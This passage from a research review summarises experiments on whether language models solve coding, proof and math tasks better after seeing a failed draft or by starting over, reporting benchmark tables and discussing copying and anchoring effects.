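The outcome counts also suggest that something was wrong with the fresh start. A receiver should do better on the problems a weaker model solved, since those tend to be easier. But GPT-5-mini, starting fresh, solved 59.8% of the problems that Gemini Flash Lite had solved and 62.4% of those it had failed. When shown the stub, it solved 96.4% of the first group. Gemini Flash, starting fresh, solved only 196 of the 300 problems that GPT-4o-mini had solved, but it solved 298 of them with a stub. A stub that does nothing probably didn't give these models an ability they lacked, particularly on problems that GPT-4o-mini can solve.

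More likely, the direct prompt often led the stronger models to write sound programs in a form that the tests rejected, for example without the expected input and output handling. Bad luck is unlikely, because the role swap repeated every model's fresh start and no score moved by more than 1.6 points. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o-mini's review raised Gemini Flash's total from 461 to 544, although GPT-4o-mini solved only 297 problems alone. That would make sense if many of Gemini Flash's failures needed only a small repair, as a format problem would. This is still an inference without the rejected programs to check.

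If this is right, the study underestimates how many problems the receivers could have solved alone and overestimates the scaffold effect by the same amount. The estimate of the content effect is more reliable because the real draft and the stub came with the same review prompt.

The null drafts for multiple-choice questions have a different problem, which is that each one names an answer letter and so isn't quite empty. On GPQA's four-option questions, that letter is right about a quarter of the time and misleading the rest. It seems to have had little effect on the stronger receivers, whose scores stayed within two points of their scores with no draft. On GPQA, the weaker receivers, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini, scored 5.1 and 3.5 points lower with the null draft than with no draft, though both drops could be chance. If the misleading letters caused the drops, part of the measured benefit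 of strong drafts comes only from not giving the model a bad hint. Measured against no draft instead of the null draft, the benefit falls from 14.6 points to 9.6 for Gemini Flash Lite and from 26.8 to 23.2 for GPT-4o-mini.

Ning and colleagues also left temperature and every other sampling setting at the providers' defaults. They didn't keep the amount of reasoning equal across conditions, so a review prompt may have helped just by making a model reason longer. All four models are small, and newer ones have replaced them.

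### Tests with other models and prompts

The closest later test has no null draft, but it covers far more models. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) tested 48 pairs of open-weight models on math, knowledge, code and reasoning. They had each model in a pair review the other's answers and compared the results with the stronger model working alone. When the stronger model reviewed, the final answers were on average 7.6 points more accurate than the weaker model's but 3.1 points less accurate than those the stronger model produced alone. Only 9 of the 96 combinations beat the stronger model alone, and none of the 9 were in code.

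This supports the finding that most of the gain from a strong reviewer comes from solving the problem again. It also suggests that the large scaffold effect on code is not general. In Ning and colleagues' experiment, the receiver scored 23 to 35 points higher when reviewing even a weak program than when starting fresh. If review prompts reliably had that effect, some of Zhang and Shrestha's code combinations should have shown it.

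Zhang and Shrestha also looked at questions that the stronger model got right on its own and the weaker one got wrong. After reading the wrong answer, the stronger model was right on only 40% of them. They attribute this to the draft, since a model that reviewed its own right answer kept it more than 90% of the time. But seeing its own right answer helps a model keep it, so an empty draft would be a more neutral comparison. In Ning and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini started fresh and correctly answered 64 of the questions the sender had failed. It got 20 of those 64 wrong when shown the failed draft, and 22 wrong when shown an empty one. Without the empty draft for comparison, a researcher would have attributed the 20 errors to the sender.

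*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. The direct and review prompts both required a complete program inside the same tags, which makes formatting less likely to favor either one.

| Model giving the final answer | Alone | Reviewing its own draft | Reviewing the other model's draft |
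|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 82.8% |

The final score depended mostly on which model reviewed and hardly at all on whose draft it read. Claude's drafts were right far more often than GPT-5.5's, but GPT-5.5 did no better with them than with its own. GPT-5.5's gain of 11 to 13 points over working alone seems to come more from a second pass or a review prompt than from anything in the drafts. Claude showed no such gain. Formatting still played some part, because one of the failed drafts that Claude "fixed" only needed its code fences removed.

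Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failures, but this is weak evidence that review helps. Claude alone failed only 10 of the 116 problems, so it must have solved at least 23 of the 33 that GPT-5.5 failed without seeing a draft. The draft and the review prompt together produced a net gain of at most 3 repairs.

A different kind of task gave a similar result. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave different models the same text to revise to an exact word count, with up to eight revisions and a precise report of the remaining error each time. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded 76.2% of the time and Qwen3 14B 17.1%. Starting from Qwen's drafts, Llama did better, at 84.6%, and Qwen slightly worse, at 15.8%. Changing the reviser therefore shifted the success rate by 59 to 69 points, compared with 1 to 8 points for changing the source of the draft.

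The evidence that failed drafts do harm is more direct. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a receiving model either another model's message or a neutral placeholder, along with the documents or database description needed for the task. Across five benchmarks and five receivers, correct messages raised accuracy and wrong ones lowered it, so the average effect was close to zero (−0.6 points). In one task, GPT-4o-mini wrote database queries as both sender and receiver. Among the 92 queries the sender got wrong, the receiver got 11 right with the placeholder but wrong with the sender's message, and none the other way round.

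But a wrong message can help if it contains enough good work. On 87 questions that require combining several facts, wrong messages from Kimi K2.6 raised the receiver's score by 10.5 points. The benefit came from questions that the receiver couldn't answer without the message. In 86% of the cases where a wrong message helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning. Kimi's messages averaged 1,640 characters, about four times the length of GPT-4o-mini's. Ning and colleagues' multiple-choice drafts had only two short reasons and a letter, which gave a receiver little to use. Their results are therefore a poor guide to the value of a long failed transcript.

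## Experiments on retries after a model's own failure

When a model retries a task it failed itself, a difference in ability can't explain a better second answer. In most experiments so far, retrying with the failed attempt in view did no better than sampling a new answer without it, and in several it did clearly worse.

### Repair and redraws on the same budget

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared self-repair, which was becoming a popular way to get better programs out of language models, with independent attempts. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama. Each model first wrote one or more programs for a problem. If none passed the tests, the model received each failed program with its error message, explained the fault and wrote a repair. They counted every program, including the repairs, and allowed the same number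 of independent attempts.

Having a model repair its failed programs sometimes worked slightly better than the same number of independent attempts, and sometimes slightly worse. Olausson and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, a set of coding challenges. When it wrote ten programs per problem and repaired each failure once, for up to 20 programs in all, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent attempts. With two first programs and ten repairs of each, for up to 22 programs, it was 0.97 times that of 22 independent attempts. Writing more first programs consistently helped, while repairing the same program more times rarely helped enough to justify the extra programs. Olausson and colleagues think this is because a larger set of first programs is more likely to include one that is nearly right. They also found it hard to predict when repair would work better than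 a new attempt, since the problems on which a model repairs well tend to be ones it can also solve by starting again.

In these experiments, the failed program and the information about its fault always came together. Verma separated them, using three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and the 378 short Python tasks of MBPP+. Each model made one attempt at every task, then up to eight retries at each task it had failed. The retry prompt took one of four forms:

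- the original prompt alone (a redraw);
- the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect;
- the failed program and the test output, with the failing input, the expected value and the actual one;
- the failed program and the test output, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting (reflection).

The 1.5B model scored 56.6% without retries, 68.8% with test output, and 74.9% with redraws. Since redraws raised the score more, the 12.2-point gain with test output shouldn't be credited to the feedback. The table shows how many of its failed tasks each model solved within eight retries.

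| Model | Failed tasks | Redraw | Failed code and notice | Failed code and test output | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 164 | 69 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 3B | 152 | 68 | 42 | 52 | 55 |
| 7B | 110 | 42 | 35 | 38 | 45 |

The two smaller models did significantly worse when shown their failed code with a bare notice than with a redraw. For the 7B model, the differences could all be due to chance. Test output did not significantly improve on the bare notice at any model size. Redraws also used the fewest tokens, partly because the models succeeded sooner and then stopped. The 1.5B model generated 63,000 tokens in total with redraws, 129,000 with test output and 345,000 with reflection.

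### What an error message adds

Verma's results suggest that test output is useless to small models, but two other experiments found that it can undo the harm done by the failed attempt.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* tested three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 model-task pairs in which eight earlier tries had all failed. Each model got four new tries per condition. Redraws solved 26 of the 290 pairs. When the prompt contained the failed program and asked for a corrected, different one, the models solved only 8. Adding up to six facts from the test run, such as an input and its expected output, brought the number back to 26. Generic advice in the same number of bullet points raised it only to 11, so most of the recovery seems to come from the content of the facts.

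The facts therefore offset the harm caused by the failed program, and the models did as well as they would have with a redraw. With so few successes, a modest difference between the two could easily have gone unnoticed. The evidence that the facts helped is also not solid, because generic advice did better than the facts in a separate sample of 60.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, examined the parts of the retry prompt in more detail. Their models wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every step and either accepts the proof or returns an error, so a wrong proof can't pass the way a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests. Li and Li chose problems that the models rarely solved from MiniF2F, a collection of olympiad-level problems in formal language. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, with its reasoning mode turned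 off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specializes in proofs.

For each problem, Li and Li kept one of the model's own failed proofs and used it in every prompt that included a failed attempt. The model then wrote four independent proofs per prompt, and the problem counted as solved if any of them passed.

| Added to the theorem | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 29 |
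| Instruction to produce a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| Instruction, notice and own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Instruction, notice, own failed proof and its compiler error | 40 | 12 |
| Instruction, notice, own failed proof and another problem's error | 26 | 16 |
| Instruction, notice and compiler error, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
| Instruction, notice and another problem's error, without the proof | 39 | 32 |
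| Instruction, notice and another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Showing Qwen its failed proof reduced the number of problems it solved from 33 to 18, and adding the compiler error raised it to 40. An error from a different problem raised it only to 26, so Qwen must have used the content of the correct error. But Qwen solved 45 problems with the instruction alone, without a failed proof or an error in the prompt. The two prompts were about level in individual proofs, with 106 passes out of 668 for the failed proof and its error and 110 for the instruction.

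An error message can thus make repair work much better without giving it an advantage over a redraw. The message's value also depended on showing the model the failed proof. Without the proof, Qwen solved 41 problems when given the correct error message and 39 when given one from another problem, a difference that could easily be chance.

Seeing its failed proof hurt DeepSeek-Prover even more, and the compiler error did not help it recover. One possible reason is that some of the errors were about names that had changed in Lean's library since the version used in DeepSeek-Prover's original evaluation. The model may not have learned the new names, in which case it could not use those errors to fix its proof.

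The first two rows of the table show that adding one sentence asking for a correct, complete proof tripled the number of problems Qwen solved. A researcher who compared the full repair prompt (40 problems) with the theorem alone (15) would wrongly attribute the gain to repair, when the instruction accounts for all of it.

Qwen was also sensitive to wording in less predictable ways. It solved 46 problems with the failure notice alone, about as many as with the instruction alone, but only 33 with both. With five prompts that combined the instruction with a string of random words, it solved between 42 and 49, so differences of a few problems between prompts mean little. The failed proof lowered the count by more than that, even when Li and Li removed the instruction. Adding the proof to the notice alone reduced Qwen's count from 46 to 23 and DeepSeek-Prover's from 32 to 8.

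### Obsolete syntax in Qwen's failed proofs

Much of Qwen's result comes from its use of an outdated version of Lean. Of its 167 failed proofs, 50 were in Lean 3, which the current checker rejects. Nearly all of the compiler errors for those proofs pointed to the same obsolete keyword, "begin". When shown a Lean 3 proof, Qwen tended to write more Lean 3, and the error message in effect indicated that the version was wrong.

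| Qwen's failed proof | Problems | Instruction only | Instruction and notice | With failed proof | With failed proof and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Lean 3 | 50 | 31 | 21 | 8 | 25 |
| Other | 117 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 15 |

On the other 117 problems, the harm from the proof and the recovery from the error could both be due to chance. Qwen solved so few of these problems under any prompt that its score had little room to drop. Thirty of them were impossible under every condition because the checker could not read the theorem, but leaving them out changes none of the main conclusions.

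A developer should therefore not expect compiler errors to help as much in general as they helped Qwen here. They helped most when the fault was simple, affected the whole proof and had a fix the model already knew. The evidence that failed proofs do harm is stronger, because DeepSeek-Prover's failed proofs were all in the current version of Lean and lowered its success by more than Qwen's failed proofs lowered Qwen's.

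### Copying the failed attempt

The most visible effect of showing a model its failed attempt is repetition. Verma compared each program with the one before it and found that 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical when the model could see the failed program, compared with 2% to 14% of redraws. In Li and Li's experiment, Qwen reproduced its failed proof exactly in 16.6% of attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%, although the prompt stated that the proof had failed.

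Prompt length alone does not explain the harm. When Li and Li replaced the model's failed proof with a failed proof of another theorem, exact copies of the original failed proof fell to 0.6% for Qwen and 1.6% for DeepSeek-Prover, and success returned to about the level seen with no failed proof in the prompt. Verma added solved examples from other tasks to the first prompt and found no clear effect on scores.

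An exact copy of a failed proof fails again, and such copying could account for most of DeepSeek-Prover's loss. The model produced 92 passing proofs with the instruction and notice, but only 25 with its failed proof in view. By a rough calculation, if 60.8% of its attempts were exact copies and the rest succeeded as often as before, it would have produced about 36. The same calculation for Qwen gives a fall from 81 passing proofs to 68, but Qwen produced only 36. Most of its loss must have come from attempts that were not exact copies, such as new proofs in the same obsolete syntax.

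The compiler error also had less effect on Qwen's copying than on its success rate. Exact copies fell from 111 to 76 of the 668 attempts, while passing proofs rose from 36 to 106. The share of proofs that closely resembled the failed one hardly changed. Qwen apparently still worked from the old proof but edited it better. Li and Li do not claim that copying causes the lower success rate.

Verma argues that copying hurts a model more when the code it copies is worse. A strong model's failed program may need only a small fix, while a weak model's may be wrong throughout. As evidence, he reports a correlation of 0.96 between a model's first-attempt score and its result with failed code relative to redraws, across six configurations that include a second model family. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B scored 20.1% on its first attempts and did 13.8 points worse with its failed code than with redraws. For Qwen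 7B, which started at 70.9%, the difference was 1.9 points.

Part of this correlation is arithmetic. Only failed tasks get a retry, so a model that fails 80% of the tasks can lose more points than one that fails 29%. Measured as a share of failed tasks, the penalty is about 17% for both DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Qwen 3B, even though Qwen 3B's first-attempt score is three times as high. With this measure, the correlation across the six configurations falls to about 0.59. Qwen 7B still has the smallest penalty, at 6.5% of its failures, which fits Verma's explanation. But six configurations are too few to establish it, especially since two are the same model at different numerical precision.

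### Long runs of retries

A single retry might understate the value of feedback if a model needs several rounds to fix its errors. Li and Li therefore let each model make up to 64 attempts at 11 problems, with ten runs per problem in each condition. The prompt kept earlier attempts until it reached a length limit, after which the oldest were dropped. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a valid proof. The redraw figures are estimated from 640 independent attempts per problem.

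| What the model saw of earlier attempts | Qwen | DeepSeek-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (redraws) | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and compiler errors | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Compiler errors only | 63.6% | 67.3% |

Failed proofs again hurt results, and compiler errors again helped Qwen but not DeepSeek-Prover. Lean 3 can't be the main cause of the harm this time, because it accounted for less than 1% of the errors in runs where the model saw its failed proofs. With only 11 problems, Qwen's 18-point gap between repair and redraws could be chance, but DeepSeek-Prover's 51-point gap is too large to be explained that way.

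Copying was even more common in these runs. When Qwen was shown its failed proofs, 73.9% of its attempts exactly repeated an earlier one, and when it was also shown the compiler errors, 65.7% did. Given only the errors, it almost never repeated an attempt. The errors are therefore safer for a developer to keep than the failed proofs, although errors alone did not beat redraws for either model.

Comparing equal numbers of attempts also understates how many tokens repair uses. A repair attempt, with failed proofs and errors in the prompt, used about 9,100 input tokens for Qwen, compared with 115 for a redraw. When Li and Li gave both methods 200,000 tokens per run, repair trailed redraws by 25.9 points for Qwen and 73.5 for DeepSeek-Prover. Under the count most favorable to repair, which includes only the tokens the model writes, the two methods were level for Qwen, but repair still trailed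 by 28.2 points for DeepSeek-Prover.

Neither model reasoned at length before it wrote a proof. A model that does might notice that its old approach won't work and drop it. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested such models, including Qwen3, smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5. On competition math and programming problems, they compared up to eight independent answers with a chain of up to eight answers, in which the model saw either its previous answer or all its earlier ones. From the independent answers, they chose the most common one in math and the program that passed the most tests in programming. The independent answers did better overall.

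Gu and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. The vote or selection step did not fully explain it, because the chains still did worse when they got the same step. Prompt length did not seem to matter either. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2% of the problems with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of each one, and 62.2% without it.

However, answers in a chain were more alike than independent ones, and models reasoned for less time when they could see earlier answers. In one chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth answer while the same test kept failing. Gu and colleagues also found that Qwen3-14B had attention patterns typical of copying, which pointed to earlier answers whether those answers were right or wrong.

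In the math chains, the model had to answer again even if its previous answer was correct, so some of the loss may come from right answers that became wrong. The programming chains with test errors are closer to an ordinary retry loop because they continued only while a program failed the visible tests. They also did worse than independent attempts.

### When a failed attempt helps

Gu and colleagues found two exceptions. On a single further attempt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when shown the earlier programs. But attempts made this way resembled one another, so when the model made several and kept the best, starting from scratch worked better. Whether the earlier programs help can therefore depend on how many more attempts a user can make.

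The second exception came from better error messages. In the ordinary setup, the model saw errors only from a few public tests, and the chain ended once a program passed them, even if it was still wrong. When Gu and colleagues also showed it errors from the hidden tests, the chains caught up with independent attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14B model, but not for a 7B model. But the hidden tests decide the score, so a user would not normally have them. Better feedback also helped in earlier work by Olausson and colleagues, where repair beat independent attempts at every budget when a stronger model explained the faults.

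*ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of a failed attempt reducing the number of answers a model needs. It tested Qwen3-1.7B-Base on AIME 2025, a high-school math competition, and compared independent attempts with pairs of attempts. If the first answer in a pair was wrong, the model saw it again with a message that it was wrong and an instruction to reflect and "try something else". Independent attempts did slightly better when there were only a few, but with very many attempts, the pairs needed about 1.7 times fewer answers (roughly 1,200) to match the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts.

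The design may explain some of the difference from the other experiments. A bad first answer could affect only one retry before the model started over, and the prompt asked for a different approach. But Dao and colleagues did not test the same instruction without the failed answer. The instruction could explain some or all of the saving, since one added sentence tripled Qwen's successes in Li and Li's experiment. The comparison also counts answers rather than tokens and covers one small model on 30 problems.

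The model in that comparison had no special training for retries. ReAPO is a training method that lets a model retry after a failure and rewards a successful retry but not the failed attempt before it. During training, the share of retries that repeated the wrong answer fell to near zero, though it fell less in the smallest model. After training, about three quarters of the 1.7B model's retries on one benchmark contained the sentence "Let's approach this problem differently". Copying therefore depends partly on training. However, a new answer doesn't prove that the model used a new approach, because the same flawed method can produce a different wrong number.

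Dao and colleagues mostly scored the trained models on their first answers. The 4B model averaged 31.0% across seven benchmarks, compared with 28.8% after standard training. Practice with failed attempts seems to have made the models better at solving problems the first time, but we can't tell from these scores whether a trained model gains more from seeing its failed attempt than from trying again without seeing it.

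### How far the results apply to current models

The clearest evidence that seeing a failed attempt does harm comes from code models with at most 7 billion parameters and from two proof-writing models that did not reason at length. Current frontier models are far more capable and usually reason before they answer. Verma's 7B model already did about as well with its failed code as without it, so the harm might disappear in stronger models or turn into a benefit. But the reasoning models in Gu and colleagues' experiments still copied their own earlier attempts. Those experiments ended before September 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

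Some evidence suggests that current models make better use of their failures. Li and Li cite work by Requena and colleagues (2026) in which having frontier models refine their Lean proofs step by step took fewer samples and cost less than having them make repeated single attempts. But the system in that work could also search Lean's library, and it managed what stayed in the prompt instead of showing the model its raw failures.

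Another sign is that GPT-5.5 did better after reviewing its own drafts in Xiang and colleagues' experiment. It reviewed correct drafts as well as failed ones, so selection on failure can't explain the gain. But Xiang and colleagues did not measure how many of the failed problems GPT-5.5 would have solved with a redraw.

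## Experiments on anchoring to a wrong solution

Most of the models that copied their own failed programs or proofs wrote their answers without reasoning at length. Cheng and colleagues tested reasoning models on eight tasks and found that most did worse when shown a wrong solution than when starting fresh, even though a model that reasons first can check a solution before relying on it.

### Anchoring in people and in models

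The idea of anchoring comes from research on human judgment. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

A failed attempt is similar to the sample solutions in *Design Fixation*, by Jansson and Smith (1991). They gave designers a problem and showed some of them a sample solution with known flaws. Those who saw it tended to copy its features, including the flaws. Some designers working on a spill-proof coffee cup, for instance, copied the sample's straw even though the instructions ruled out straws.

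Most tests of anchoring in language models follow the wheel-of-fortune experiment, in which people saw an arbitrary number before estimating a quantity. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used two kinds of question. In one, a model says whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then estimates the number. In the other, it reads that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then answers a question about a pelican's weight. For the first kind, they divided the gap between the median answers after a high and a low anchor by the gap between the anchors. The result is 0 if the anchor has no influence and 1 if the answers move as far as the anchors do. People usually score 0.4 to 0.6. Over both kinds, the share of questions with clear anchoring ranged from 22% to 61% across the 11 models and was lowest for the two reasoning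 models.

These results are a poor guide to how a failed attempt affects a model's next answer. A model has no reason to use a stray number, but it can sensibly draw on a wrong solution, which contains a method and often some correct steps. The measurements also differ, since numerical tests record how far an estimate moves and wrong-solution tests record whether the model still gets the right answer.

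In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), numerical anchors did not shift the answers of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model, on general knowledge questions (a median index of 0). When the questions were about invented quantities, its answers nearly matched the anchor (0.90 to 1.01). Knowing the answer protected the model from numerical anchors, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments it lost accuracy on problems it could often solve.

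### Wrong drafts in front of reasoning models

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on four sets of competition math problems (AIME and HMMT, 2024 and 2025), science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU-Redux, the code-reasoning benchmark CRUXEval-I, and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle.

For each task, the researchers ran the eight open-weight models and used answers from the best three as drafts. They kept only problems for which those three had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. These choices made the drafts realistic and the problems hard but solvable, but they also made the test sets small, leaving only 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems.

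In the fresh-start condition, the model saw the problem and a request to think step by step. In the other conditions, it also saw one or two wrong drafts without their hidden reasoning. It was told to check each draft, give a verdict, and then write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas. Each model answered each question 16 times. The table shows results for six of the models on AIME 2024.

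| Model | Fresh start | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |

Without a draft, GPT-OSS-20B answered 83 of 160 questions correctly. When it was shown one wrong draft, it lost 55 of those correct answers, while GPT-5 lost only one of its 142 correct answers. Across all eight tasks, a wrong draft lowered the open-weight models' scores in 62 of 64 combinations of model and task.

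Extra tries did not make up for seeing a wrong draft. GPT-OSS-20B solved 83.1% of the AIME 2024 problems within five fresh tries but only 40.0% within five tries when shown a wrong draft, less than it solved in a single fresh try. When it repeatedly refined its own latest answer, right or wrong, its accuracy fell from round to round, while a majority vote over independent answers became more accurate as the number of answers grew. Correct drafts raised its AIME 2024 score to 73.1%.

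Because of the cost, Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and the two Gemini models only on the math sets, which have 60 problems combined. Across all 60, GPT-5's score fell from 86.0% to 82.8% when it was shown one wrong draft, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 95.8% to 94.2%. Drops this small could be due to chance. Half of the 12 scores listed for Gemini 3 Pro, including all three on AIME 2025, are also identical to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

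### How much of the drop comes from the prompt

The fresh start had no draft and also used a different prompt. The experiment did not include a null draft, so the drop combines the scaffold effect with the content effect.

For GPT-OSS-20B, the scaffold seems to matter more. When Cheng and colleagues kept the wrong draft but removed the instruction to check it, the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 17.5% to 41.3%. That left it 11 points below its score when starting fresh, compared with 34 points below when the instruction was included. Across the four math sets, removing the instruction eliminated between 57% and 84% of the drop. The study's most dramatic result, which comes from this model alone, is therefore largely an effect of that instruction.

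The other models did not follow this pattern. Removing the instruction to check the draft made little difference to Nemotron-32B and the Qwen3 models on AIME 2024. On GPQA, they scored higher with the instruction than without it. Nemotron-32B scored 66.8% from a fresh start, 49.4% when asked to check the wrong draft, and 39.4% when shown the draft without that instruction. For these models, the draft is a more likely cause of the lower scores than the instruction to check it.

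### What a new answer takes from the draft

A model can reject a draft and still follow its approach. To measure this, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches meet. The *tree edit distance* between two answers is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one number or operation.

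Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the draft is (8 × 6) ÷ (4 + 2), which makes 8. The answer (8 × 6) ÷ (4 − 2) makes 24 and has a distance of 1 from the draft, since only the plus sign changes. The answer 2 × (8 + 6) − 4 also makes 24, but its distance is 5, since one has to replace the division sign with a minus sign, remove the plus sign and the 2, and put both back in other places.

When models were shown a wrong draft, their answers were closer to it than the answers they wrote without one. This was also true when they were shown two drafts, and when the prompt no longer invited them to reuse sound ideas. Staying close to a draft isn't harmful in itself, because a wrong draft sometimes needs only one change, as the first answer in the example shows. But GPT-OSS-20B's score on these puzzles fell from 78.3% to 41.6%, so staying close to the draft often meant keeping an approach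 that didn't work.

It is less clear which part of a draft influences a model most. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) altered worked solutions shown to small models and found that the final answer line mattered far more than the reasoning above it. A 3-billion-parameter model was right 95% of the time when the reasoning was wrong but the answer line was correct, and 40% of the time when the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong. If larger models behave similarly, deleting the answer from a failed draft, which Cheng and colleagues did not try, could remove much of the harm.

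### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

In a retry loop, the model usually knows that the earlier attempt failed. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran a version in which they told the model several times in the prompt that the draft's answer was incorrect and must not be copied. The table shows GPQA results for this condition and for two methods of cleaning up the draft before the model uses it.

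| Model | Fresh start | Wrong draft | Labeled as wrong | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 35.7% | 44.1% | 46.9% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 16.9% | 32.1% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 64.9% | 48.2% | 68.5% |
| Nemotron-7B | 51.6% | 35.3% | 50.3% | 35.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 54.9% | 27.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 27.1% | 38.2% | 25.2% | 45.3% |

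Cheng and colleagues conclude that an error signal is not enough, because scores with the label usually stayed below those from a fresh start. But the label still helped in most cases. It raised the score in 31 of 32 combinations of model and task for the four Nemotron and Qwen3 models, and it recovered most of Nemotron-32B's loss on GPQA. The exceptions were mainly the GPT-OSS models on math, where the label helped little or not at all. GPT-OSS-120B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 43.8% to 25.0% with the label.

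On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models scored higher when shown a wrong draft labeled as wrong than when starting fresh. Nemotron-32B, for example, rose from 67.2% to 80.3%. The questions are multiple choice, so ruling out one option may account for the gain.

Cheng and colleagues also analyzed only the runs in which the model itself judged the draft incorrect. In these runs, Nemotron-7B scored 83.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 67.8% from a fresh start. The draft may not have caused this gain, because a model is more likely to spot the error in runs where it understands the problem, and the fresh starts were not filtered in this way. GPT-OSS-20B scored only 28.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.9% from a fresh start, even though the filter would tend to raise its score. Recognizing a mistake therefore doesn't always restore a model's usual performance.

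### Filtering the draft or starting over

The table's last two columns show two attempts to repair the context. In the first, the model rewrote the draft and then solved the problem with the rewrite in view, but the rewrite often kept the wrong approach. In the second, the model wrote a plan without seeing the draft, kept only the draft's steps that seemed correct and fit the plan, and then solved the problem using those steps.

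Filtering brought every model to within about four points of its fresh-start score on GPQA. But a developer could get the fresh-start score by deleting the draft, which takes one pass instead of three. Filtering is worth the extra passes only if it clearly beats the fresh-start score, as it did for Nemotron-32B on HMMT 2025 (92.0%, compared with 80.4%). But those passes also gave the model more chances to work on the problem, and filtering was not compared with the same number of redraws. On CRUXEval-I, Qwen3-32B scored 62.9% with filtered drafts and 75.8% without any draft.

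The other approach was to train GPT-OSS-20B to start over. Cheng and colleagues built 80,000 examples of reasoning, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. In the examples with a wrong draft, the model finds an error and then solves the problem without referring to the draft again. In the others, it confirms that the draft is correct and reuses its answer.

| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
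|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | 51.9% | 51.9% | 40.2% | 58.6% |
| Wrong draft | 17.5% | 18.8% | 13.3% | 20.5% |
| Wrong draft, after training | 40.6% | 20.7% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Wrong draft, no instruction to check it | 41.3% | 46.6% | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| Correct draft | 73.1% | 73.6% | 70.3% | 76.8% |
| Correct draft, after training | 50.6% | 49.0% | 44.9% | 49.1% |

Training improved the scores with wrong drafts, but deleting the instruction to check the draft did at least as well on every set and much better on three. Training also made the model worse at using correct drafts. On all the sets except AIME 2024, training would lower the overall score unless roughly 80% or more of the drafts were wrong. In a retry loop with reliable tests, every draft is wrong, but not showing the draft is simpler.

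*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed reasoning by Qwen3-4B at ten evenly spaced points and had the model continue from each point 16 times. In the examples it presents, continuations from early cuts often reached the right answer, while those from later cuts rarely did. A partial reset could therefore keep some useful work, if there is a way to identify where the attempt went wrong.

Hudes also provides a little evidence from a working system that moved from fast attempts to slower reasoning attempts with the same model. When the reasoning attempts began in a fresh conversation with a short note about the earlier ones, the system solved 222 and 219 of the 225 exercises in two runs. When they continued the old conversation, it solved 215 to 217. Hudes describes the benefit of the fresh conversation as likely but modest.

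### Recovering from a misleading insertion

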